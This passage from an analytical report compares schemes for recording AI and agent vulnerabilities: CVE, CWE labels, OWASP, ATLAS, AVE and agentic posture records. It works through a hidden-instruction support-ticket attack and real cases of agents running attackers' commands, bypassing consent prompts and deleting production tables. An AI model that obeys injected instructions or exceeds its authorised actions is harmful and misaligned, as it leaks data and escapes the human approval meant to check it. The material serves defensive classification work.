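But a vendor could also avoid reports by promising less. Cattell and colleagues give this example of a scope statement: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." Under that statement, the ticket attack would not count as a flaw. They propose that widely adopted uses should enter the scope even if the vendor never planned for them, so a vendor could not easily exclude the reading of support tickets. It is less clear whether the panel could overrule an explicit exclusion of prompt injection. The pilot had not taken place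 when the paper appeared, so the paper offers no evidence of how often vendors and panels would disagree.

### Records of what happened

Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy, first published in December 2024, describes incidents and vulnerabilities in separate records and links them. One vulnerability may cause several incidents, and one incident may depend on several vulnerabilities. In the ticket case, the incident record would contain the date, the agent's defences at the time, the attacker's intent, any law broken, the harm, and whether other systems could be attacked the same way. The vulnerability record would contain the exact model version and the system prompt, which a CVE record can hold only as free text.

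The taxonomy isn't yet suited to agents. Its "access" field records who could reach the model and its data, but the ticket attack succeeded because of what the agent could reach. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge this gap and are consulting another 20 experts on how to close it.

Their definition of an incident is also narrow. The event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The leaked contract would qualify if it contained legally protected personal data. If the email bounced, the attack might not count as an incident, even though other companies would learn almost as much from it. The AI Incident Database, a large public collection drawn mostly from news stories, also accepts near-harms.

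To test whether people would use the fields consistently, three of the researchers independently tagged five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags coders share divided by the number of different tags they use. The average was 0.71, where 1 is complete agreement, and the coders disagreed most about harm. This result is encouraging, but the sample was tiny and the coders had helped design the scheme. ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was lower, at about 0.55, so the researchers recommend using language models only to support people who classify incidents.

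Bieringer and colleagues want a governing body, similar to the CVE Numbering Authorities, to review incidents and assign them identifiers. No such body exists yet, but the taxonomy has gone further than most academic proposals. In late 2025 the European standards organisation ETSI chose it as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some providers to report serious incidents, so companies have a practical reason to want a standard format.

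Contributors may leave a long form mostly blank. The vulnerability record has 17 fields and the incident record has 18, and early reviewers called the scheme bureaucratic. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries in the AI Incident Database contain only basic details because contributors rarely complete the optional classifications.

### The agentic posture vulnerability

In the ticket case, the agent may have worked exactly as its documentation describes. The company gave it access to confidential files, let it email strangers, and removed the approval step. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, propose a record for this kind of exposure, which they call an "agentic posture vulnerability" (APV). It is a lasting gap between what people authorised an agent to do and what the agent can cause. They developed the idea for coding agents, but their four conditions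 also fit the support agent:

1. The arrangement that creates the exposure outlasts any single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for the company to govern the agent properly.

Salomon and colleagues at Bluebear Security give an anonymised example from a team of three developers. The developers had switched off approval for individual commands because the requests slowed them down. The team's agents could also reach live production databases. During ordinary debugging, two agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary, the developers had intended to rebuild them, and the company lost no data.

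An analyst who looked only at the two deletions would correctly close both cases as harmless. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a temporary table from a critical one, so the next task could have destroyed something important. An APV record would stay open until the company changed the set-up or formally accepted the risk.

Salomon and colleagues specify eight groups of information as the minimum for a record. For the support ticket, they might look like this:

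| Field | Example for the support ticket |
|---|---|
| Identity and class | Support agent can email confidential files to outsiders; unsafe autonomy settings and an over-broad email connection |
| Exposure window and scope | From the day the agent had both kinds of access without approval; all support staff who use it |
| Mandate basis | The worker asked for a draft reply, and company policy forbids sharing contracts |
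| Effective authority and gap | The agent can read contracts and send email to any address, with no check before sending |
| Evidence | Settings, email logs and the malicious ticket |
| Owner and disposition | The head of IT will correct the set-up by a stated date |
| Remediation | Remove access to contracts and require approval for new addresses |
| Closure evidence | Repeated tests in which the agent tries to send a contract and fails |

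The record passes through a five-step lifecycle. The company confirms that the agent can cause the effect, identifies everyone and everything affected, and assigns an owner. It then decides whether to correct the set-up or accept the risk for a limited time. To correct the set-up, it changes the agent's authority or adds a check, then tests every affected set-up. A filter that removed white text from tickets would not be enough to close the record, because a visible instruction could still cause the agent to send out a contract.

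"Effective authority" means what the agent can cause once the company's controls take effect. If the email server blocked all outside addresses, the agent could not send the contract to the outsider, whatever its own settings allowed. This makes the APV a good way to apply the NCSC's advice to limit the damage from successful injections.

The definition of the mandate needs more work. Salomon and colleagues would reconstruct the mandate from evidence that includes users' instructions, company policy and tickets, presumably the work tickets that a team writes for itself. In the support case, however, the attacker wrote the ticket, so a careless reviewer or an automated tool could treat the hidden instruction as authorisation. The record would need to show who wrote each piece of evidence and whether that person had the right to give the agent orders.

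Other parts of the definition depend on judgement, including which effects are "consequential" and which tasks a company should expect. The single example shows what an APV is but not how common APVs are, and the underlying records are confidential. Salomon and colleagues don't claim to have found a new cause of failure, and they point out that CVE already covers ordinary defects in coding agents, such as CVE-2025-55284, which affected the confirmation step in Anthropic's Claude Code. An APV belongs to one company's set-up, so its identifier has little meaning elsewhere and can't be used to warn other customers of the same product.

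### AVE, a developer's scheme for agents

Bawbel, a developer of security tools for agents, publishes a scheme called Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE). Bawbel's *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* explains that each record covers a "distinct attack class", which makes AVE closer to ATLAS than to CVE. However, Bawbel calls AVE a vulnerability database, and its name and identifiers, such as AVE-2026-00001, resemble those of CVE.

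By May 2026, AVE had 45 records. Its format, version 0.2.0, includes a description of the attack, detection methods, signs that the attack has happened, prevention advice, and links to the OWASP, NIST and ATLAS frameworks. It lists affected platforms but has no field for affected or fixed versions. A security team could use AVE to decide what a scanner should look for, but not to find out whether an update had removed a flaw.

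AVE-2026-00010, "Hidden Instruction Concealment", comes close to being an identifier for shadow prompting. The ticket also fits "Goal Hijacking via Prompt Injection" and, depending on how the agent received the text, "Tool Result Manipulation" or "File Content Injection". The severity scores of these four entries range from 4.4 to 6.1, so the analyst's choice affects how urgent the problem appears. The ticket is also not one of the four types of component that the format allows, which are a skill (a file of instructions for an agent), a server that provides tools, a system prompt and a plug-in.

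AVE's scores have a more serious problem. Bawbel states that it uses version 0.8 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, but its formula is different. It averages the CVSS score and the sum of ten agent factors, while OWASP's formula uses the factors to raise the CVSS score. Two of Bawbel's ten factors also differ from OWASP's. For AVE-2026-00001, the CVSS score is 8.5, the factors add up to 7.5, and both multipliers are 1. The two formulas give:

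AVE: (8.5 + 7.5) ÷ 2 = 8.0, which is High

OWASP: 8.5 + (10 − 8.5) × 0.75 = 9.6, which is Critical

The summary at the top of the list also counts three High records and two Low ones, but the list contains four High and one Low. These mistakes would be easy to correct, but someone who compared an AVE score with another organisation's AIVSS score would currently reach the wrong conclusion.

Anyone can propose an AVE record on GitHub if they provide a real case or a working demonstration. But there is little evidence that anyone outside Bawbel relies on AVE. The tools listed in its documentation are Bawbel's own scanner and information service, and Bawbel's *Security Policy* directs sensitive submissions to the same email address as bug reports about the scanner. AVE is currently one developer's public list of detection targets, with no counterpart to the hundreds of organisations that assign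 CVE IDs or to the process for resolving disputes between them.

### The support ticket in each scheme

| Scheme | How it would record the event | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection with a privacy goal | The product, the date and the agent's permissions |
| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence of techniques, or a case study | Affected versions and whether a fix exists |
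| OWASP list for language models | Prompt injection, information disclosure and excessive agency | Everything specific to this case |
| OWASP list for agents | Goal hijacking and tool misuse | Everything specific to this case |
| AVID | A report of one failure in a named system | Any vulnerability entry, until AVID resumes them |
| AI-CVE proposal | A flaw in a product, with model details and mitigation | The theft itself and the agent's tools |
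| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | The ticket and the forbidden email, as evidence against the model card | The whole event, if the card excludes prompt injection |
| AI security incident taxonomy | The date, harm, defences, model version and system prompt | A proper account of the agent's permissions |
| Agentic posture vulnerability | The company's risky set-up and the steps needed to correct it | Any public warning to other companies |
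| AVE | One or more kinds of attack, with signs to look for | The product's version, the company and the date |
| CVE | A flaw in the agent product, if a CNA finds one | The company's settings and the theft |

The CVE row is uncertain because the customer switched off the approval step, and the maker could argue that its product was secure until then. A CNA might still assign an ID if the product passed invisible text to the model without warning, or if the approval step was off by default. Otherwise, a real theft by hidden instruction would not appear in CVE, and other customers could learn about it only from an AVID report, an ATLAS case study or an incident record.

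### A separate database or an extended CVE

Fazelnia and colleagues want a separate database because they think CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code, whereas an AI system's weaknesses may lie in its training data or its behaviour. Cattell and colleagues complain of inconsistency. A method for copying a Proofpoint machine-learning model received CVE-2019-20634, but a method for getting past Cylance's malware detector received only a note from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. A database with its own rules could treat such cases alike. It could also accept jailbreaks, biased answers and skewed summaries without anyone having to show a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

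But a new database would still need a definition of what belongs in it. AVID has more freedom than CVE and years of experience with AI failures, yet it has stopped publishing vulnerability entries because there is no agreed definition. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure avoids a universal definition by relying on each vendor's model card, so what counts as a flaw depends on how the vendor words the card.

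CVE records can also already hold most of the fields in the AI-CVE proposal. The obvious addition is information about the model. CVE has grown in this way before. Cattell and colleagues recount that it began in 1999, and that the standard product names, weakness labels and severity scores people now expect alongside each record came years later.

Running another catalogue would also take a lot of work. NIST has already given up analysing every CVE record, and a new database would need its own reviewers, rules and appeals process. AVID spares contributors a long form by using an AI agent to turn a web page into a draft report. But the agent reads untrusted pages, which exposes it to the kind of attack it helps document. A hidden instruction on a page could distort the report, so a person should compare each draft with the original page.

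The strongest practical argument for CVE is that companies already use it. Their scanners recognise CVE IDs, and software makers know how to respond to them. Four of the nine databases that Bieringer and colleagues compare link to CVE. A company that had to search several catalogues could easily miss a warning, and the same flaw might appear in them under different names. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) similarly call for clear criteria for bringing AI weaknesses into existing vulnerability frameworks.

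Flaws in identifiable products should therefore stay in CVE, with an optional block of AI-specific information. For a hidden-instruction attack, the block could contain the model and version tested, the system prompt if the maker will disclose it, the connected tools, how the hidden text reached the model, and the number of attempts and successes. The maker wouldn't have to supply all of this. CISA already adds its own assessments to other organisations' CVE records, and a group with AI expertise could do the same.

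Even if CVE were extended, some records would belong elsewhere. Incidents such as thefts need a separate public database, which could cite a CVE ID when a product flaw contributed. Failures without a security impact, such as biased answers, need something like Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. APV records of one company's risky settings can stay inside the company, which has to act on them. In the ticket case, the company would correct its own settings under an APV record and publish an incident report to warn others. If the maker later found that its product had also failed to apply a security setting, it could publish a CVE record, and the incident report could link to it.

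## Where classification still breaks down

Extra fields for AI would make CVE records more informative, but analysts would still have to decide how many flaws there are, what caused each one and whether anyone broke a rule. Specialists already disagree about what belongs in CVE, as the mixed results of the CVE AI Working Group's survey showed.

### Three models, four applications

Suppose a researcher writes a hidden instruction that makes an assistant email a confidential file to a stranger. The attack works on three models from different companies. Four applications each let customers choose any of the three, and the attack succeeds at least some of the time in every combination. The researcher has found one technique, which affects three models, four applications and twelve combinations of model and application.

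A defender needs to look at pairings of applications and models. A company that runs the second application with the third model wants to know whether that combination is exposed, and the other eleven matter only if it is considering a switch. Each supplier needs to count what it can repair, which is one application or one model. The researcher should claim one technique but publish results for all twelve pairings, because the attack may succeed more often in some than in others.

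Counting every pairing of the four applications and three models would give a database a misleading total of 12. If the applications added a fourth model equally easy to fool, the total would rise to 16, even though nobody had made a new mistake in the applications' code. Repairs would also lower the total unevenly. Fixing one application would remove three pairings, successfully fixing one model would remove four, and doing both would remove six.

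Under the CVE counting rules, this case would most likely get four IDs, one for each application. Each application's maker could have blocked emails to new addresses, so each application without that block has its own fixable flaw. If all four had copied the flaw from a shared library, they would share one ID. If no application could use the models safely, the IDs would go to the models instead, and there would probably be three because each company has to retrain its own. Twelve IDs, one for each pairing of application and model, would be hard to justify because a repair normally changes a whole application or a whole model.

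GCVE lists two flaws in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that show why it helps to count flaws by fix rather than by technique. In CVE-2026-18733, a prompt could switch off the request for human consent before the agent ran operating-system commands. In CVE-2026-78379, published three weeks later, a crafted prompt could do much the same for the tool that runs Python code. The technique was the same, but version 0.8.0 fixed only CVE-2026-18733, and CVE-2026-78379 remained until version 0.8.5. A single record would have made it harder for users of 0.8.0 to see that they were still exposed to the second flaw.

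The best arrangement is one CVE ID for each separately fixable flaw, with a link to a catalogue entry for the technique and a table of the pairings tested. A defender could then look up a particular pairing without the database treating it as a separate vulnerability.

### Which link in the chain is the cause

One flaw in MoviePilot was easy to classify. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11416* (2026), the program built a downloaded file's path from a name supplied by a remote storage service, so a name containing `../` could place the file outside the download folder. This is path traversal, and the code that builds the path is the obvious cause.

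CVE-2026-77931, the MoviePilot flaw that let a web page run commands through the program's AI model, is harder. VulnCheck gave GCVE's source record the title "Command Injection via ExecuteCommandTool", but its only weakness label is CWE-1427, for prompting. The attack passes through several links, and each suggests a different label and a different repair:

| Link in the chain | Label it suggests | Repair it suggests |
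|---|---|---|
| The model receives a web page's text along with genuine instructions | CWE-1427, the prompting weakness | Keep untrusted text apart from instructions |
| The model can confirm its own dangerous commands | CWE-862, missing authorization | Require a person's approval |
| The tool passes any command to the operating system | CWE-78, operating-system command injection | Allow only a short list of safe commands |
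| The command runs in an administrator's session | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Run the agent with fewer rights |

The title and the label conflict less than they seem to, because CWE treats CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection in which the prompt is the command. But the title refers to commands that the host computer runs, and ordinary injection into those has a different remedy. CIRCL's *GHSA-xj5p-8h7g-76m7* describes such a case in lara-mcp, which connects agents to a translation service. lara-mcp pasted its input into a system command, so an attacker could add a second command with characters such as `&&`. The developer could prevent this by ensuring that the system never interprets the input as part of the command. The same precaution would not stop the attack on MoviePilot, because its tool is supposed to receive a whole command.

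MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* tells analysts to label the underlying weakness, not its result, such as an attacker's ability to execute code. That rules out some labels but doesn't settle which to use when two weaknesses are both causes, so analysts label similar cases differently. MS-Agent, a framework for autonomous agents, could also run an attacker's commands after processing outside content. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes this as command injection, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* gives the label CISA supplied, CWE-77. A search for CWE-1427 alone would find MoviePilot but miss MS-Agent.

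A record can carry several labels, which sometimes solves this problem. In Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, a project folder could contain files that replaced the AI agent's system prompt. The record that GCVE reproduces has two labels because the flaw has two parts. CWE-829, which is for products that include functionality from an untrusted source, covers Theia loading the file, and CWE-1427 covers the file's text becoming the agent's instructions.

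Extra labels can also mislead. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du et al., 2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-25639, in which instructions in untrusted documents could make an AI application put malicious script into a web page. The record already had two correct labels for this kind of flaw, which is called cross-site scripting. Although the attack involved no system command, the NVD then added a label for command injection, and nobody removed it.

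Multiple labels on a record are most useful when the record explains how they relate. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* describes a composite as a set of weaknesses that can create a vulnerability only when all are present at once. MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 presents some of its examples as chains, including one in which prompt injection leads a database tool to run an attacker's Python code.

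MoviePilot's flaw is closer to a composite, because the attack requires two weaknesses. The model could already approve its own commands before any malicious web page arrived, and it followed the page's instructions. The record should therefore carry both CWE-1427 and a label for the missing approval, with a note that the approval step is the easier of the two to fix reliably.

### How reliable the labels are

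Nong and colleagues' example comes from an August 2026 audit of 15,556 flaws in open-source software. The flaws became public between 2017 and 2026, and all had a published fix. The audit used CWEAgent, a tool built on language models. One part gathers the description, advisory, patch and code for a flaw, and summarises its cause and effects. A second part picks the best match from 842 CWE entries without using the NVD's label. If the two labels differ, a model from another company compares both with the evidence. The results were:

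| Outcome | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The tool and the NVD had the same label | 49.70% |
| The two labels overlapped, for example because one was broader | 25.01% |
| The NVD's label was a defensible alternative | 6.36% |
| The NVD was right and the tool was wrong | 15.30% |
| The evidence contradicted the NVD's label | 3.63% |

The audit accepted more than 96% of the labels as correct or at least defensible (the first four rows combined), so the first figure doesn't mean that half of them are wrong. Two of the researchers then read the evidence for all 564 labels in the last row. They confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of the total, and considered the other 130 defensible.

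The true error rate is probably somewhat higher than 2.8%, because the researchers didn't check every label the tool accepted. The judging model missed eight of the 50 known errors included in one test. The tool's accuracy also depended on how hard the cases were. In another test, it chose the right label for 85 of 100 flaws, but these were flaws whose labels both researchers thought were clear.

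The audit gives no separate figure for CWE-1427, but hidden-instruction flaws may well be harder to label than the average flaw it covers. The tool and the NVD agreed exactly on 89% of cross-site scripting flaws, but on only 18% of flaws in the authorization family, where many labels were broad or hard to tell apart. MoviePilot's flaw has at least four plausible labels, so it looks more like the authorization flaws. The most common mistake, accounting for 23.1% of the confirmed errors, was labeling a flaw's consequence instead of its cause. An analyst could easily make the same mistake when a hidden instruction leads to a stolen file.

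Nong and colleagues found that the organisation assigning the CVE ID was a better guide to a label's precision than the severity of the flaw. VulnCheck, which labelled MoviePilot, gave exactly the same label as the tool on 43% of 293 flaws, compared with 84% for the WordPress security company Wordfence. The evidence contradicted only 3.75% of VulnCheck's labels, close to the average, and the tool was at fault in another 26% of cases, so the low match rate doesn't mean VulnCheck was careless.

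There is much less evidence about whether people agree when they classify AI attacks. Nong and colleagues' two reviewers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, but they were judging mostly ordinary software flaws. The kappa of 0.76 in the study of GitHub's advisories is more relevant. A test of an AI incident taxonomy had encouraging results but covered only five incidents. Piao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.82 for AI vulnerabilities, but their coders were sorting passages from company policies.

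In all these studies, the people comparing answers belonged to the same research team, so the results are weak evidence of whether GitLab, VulnCheck and CISA would classify the same hidden instruction the same way. Even one organisation's decisions can be hard to reconcile. Under CVSS 3.1, Amazon scored the Strands flaw involving system commands at 8.8 and the one involving Python at 8.1. Under CVSS 4.0, it scored them at 7.5 and 9.2, reversing their order. One reason is that Amazon listed user interaction as required for the first attack but not the second, although both begin with a crafted prompt. The difference may be genuine, but the records don't explain it.

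A high percentage of agreement isn't enough to make a taxonomy usable, because analysts who apply one label to most cases will often agree by chance. Suppose two analysts each apply CWE-1427 to 80 of 100 flaws and a second label to the rest. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 68% of the flaws (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is:

(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

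Detailed taxonomies are also hard to apply consistently. Chang and colleagues' scheme describes an attack by nine yes-or-no properties. If two analysts agreed on each property 95% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would give the same full description only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). To reach 90%, they would have to agree on each property almost 99% of the time.

A kappa of at least 0.8 would be a reasonable requirement for fields that people search or use to trigger automatic action, such as the weakness and the affected component. With two equally common labels, analysts would have to agree on at least nine cases out of ten to reach it. A lower kappa could be acceptable for notes that a person will read anyway, such as the attacker's likely motive. In a convincing test, analysts from several organisations, none of whom had helped design the taxonomy, would classify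 the same evidence, including awkward cases such as MoviePilot.

High agreement between analysts would not prove that their labels were correct, because two analysts who rely on the same misleading description may choose the same wrong label. MITRE advises analysts to check a label with a colleague whose skills and experience differ slightly from their own. This would catch some of these errors if the colleague also looked at the code.

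### Who may give instructions

In 2022, OpenAI apparently added words to DALL-E 2 prompts. This was shadow prompting in Salvaggio's older sense, in which the provider does the rewriting. If an intruder on OpenAI's servers had added the same words, the model would have received the same input, but the change would have been an attack. An analyst with only the prompt and the picture couldn't tell the two cases apart. They would also need to know who had permission to change the prompt.

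The CVE definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The implicit policy is obvious when an agent sends private files to a stranger. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-based view, on which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits SQL or a language model, so nobody needs a written policy to classify data theft. This view is less helpful for a skewed summary or a forbidden topic, where the harm depends on what the product was supposed to do.

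CVE-2026-4399, a record from March 2026, describes a flaw in Millie, a chatbot made by 1millionbot. Users could get round Millie's restrictions on what it would discuss by phrasing a question so that an answer of "true" made the model carry out an instruction. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, assigned the identifier. The description that GCVE reproduces warns that attackers could use the service "for purposes other than those originally intended", but it doesn't cite any published statement of those purposes.

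INCIBE rated the loss of confidentiality from the flaw in the Millie chatbot as high, and the flaw scored 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. MoviePilot's flaw has the same score, although it could give an attacker control of the host computer. Readers can't judge whether Millie's rating is fair without knowing what information the chatbot was supposed to withhold. The record also lists version 3.6.0 as affected while stating that 3.6.0 contains the fix.

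Some AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave, which could supply part of the missing policy. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked instructions by their source and gave those in file attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. Under such a rule, a model that follows instructions written in white text in a supplier's proposal is not behaving as intended, even if nobody loses any data.

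A model's specification is a target for training, and no current model meets it perfectly. Gray Swan's competition produced successful attacks on every model tested. If each departure from a specification counted as a vulnerability, every model would have a permanent CVE record for being open to prompt injection, and customers would learn almost nothing from it. A model's specification also can't be used to determine whether a particular office assistant may email strangers, because the application's developer decides that.

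Model cards have a similar limitation, because one model may serve thousands of applications with different permissions. They are better at documenting what the provider does. OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, a similar document, disclosed that ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts, so an analyst could treat that rewriting as intended behaviour. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would use model cards to judge reports from outsiders, but a vendor could then avoid criticism by promising very little.

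Vendors' disclosure policies don't solve this problem. Piao and colleagues classed only 17% of the AI vendors they studied as proactive, meaning they clarified which AI reports they would accept. Even a proactive vendor's policy can state which reports it accepts without explaining whose instructions its product should follow.

The application's developer is in the best position to publish the missing policy, because it connects the model to documents and tools. The policy could be a short table listing who may instruct the assistant, what they may instruct it about, and which actions always need approval. For the office assistant, the developer would control the system prompt and the user would set the task. The assistant could use information from retrieved documents but would not follow instructions in them. The table would also disclose any wording that the developer or the model's provider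 adds to users' prompts.

Analysts could then classify a hidden instruction by the rule it broke. If text in a document made the assistant send a file, the assistant would have violated the policy, and a CNA could look for the flaw that allowed it. If the provider added wording that the table didn't disclose, it would have misled its customers, but that would normally be grounds for a complaint about its conduct, not a software vulnerability report. Any wording disclosed in the table would be intended behaviour.

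Theia's prompt files show why the rule has to cover the source of an instruction as well as its effect. A team might reasonably use these files to customise an agent for its own project. The danger was that Theia loaded them automatically, even when a stranger had written the project. A policy that allowed prompt files only from projects the user had chosen to trust would allow the team's files and block the stranger's, even if the text were identical.

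A published policy can establish whether an instruction was authorised, but not whether it was fair. For example, a provider could openly reserve the right to add hidden wording that favours its own products. Users might have good reason to object to the policy itself, but a CVE record would be the wrong place to do so.
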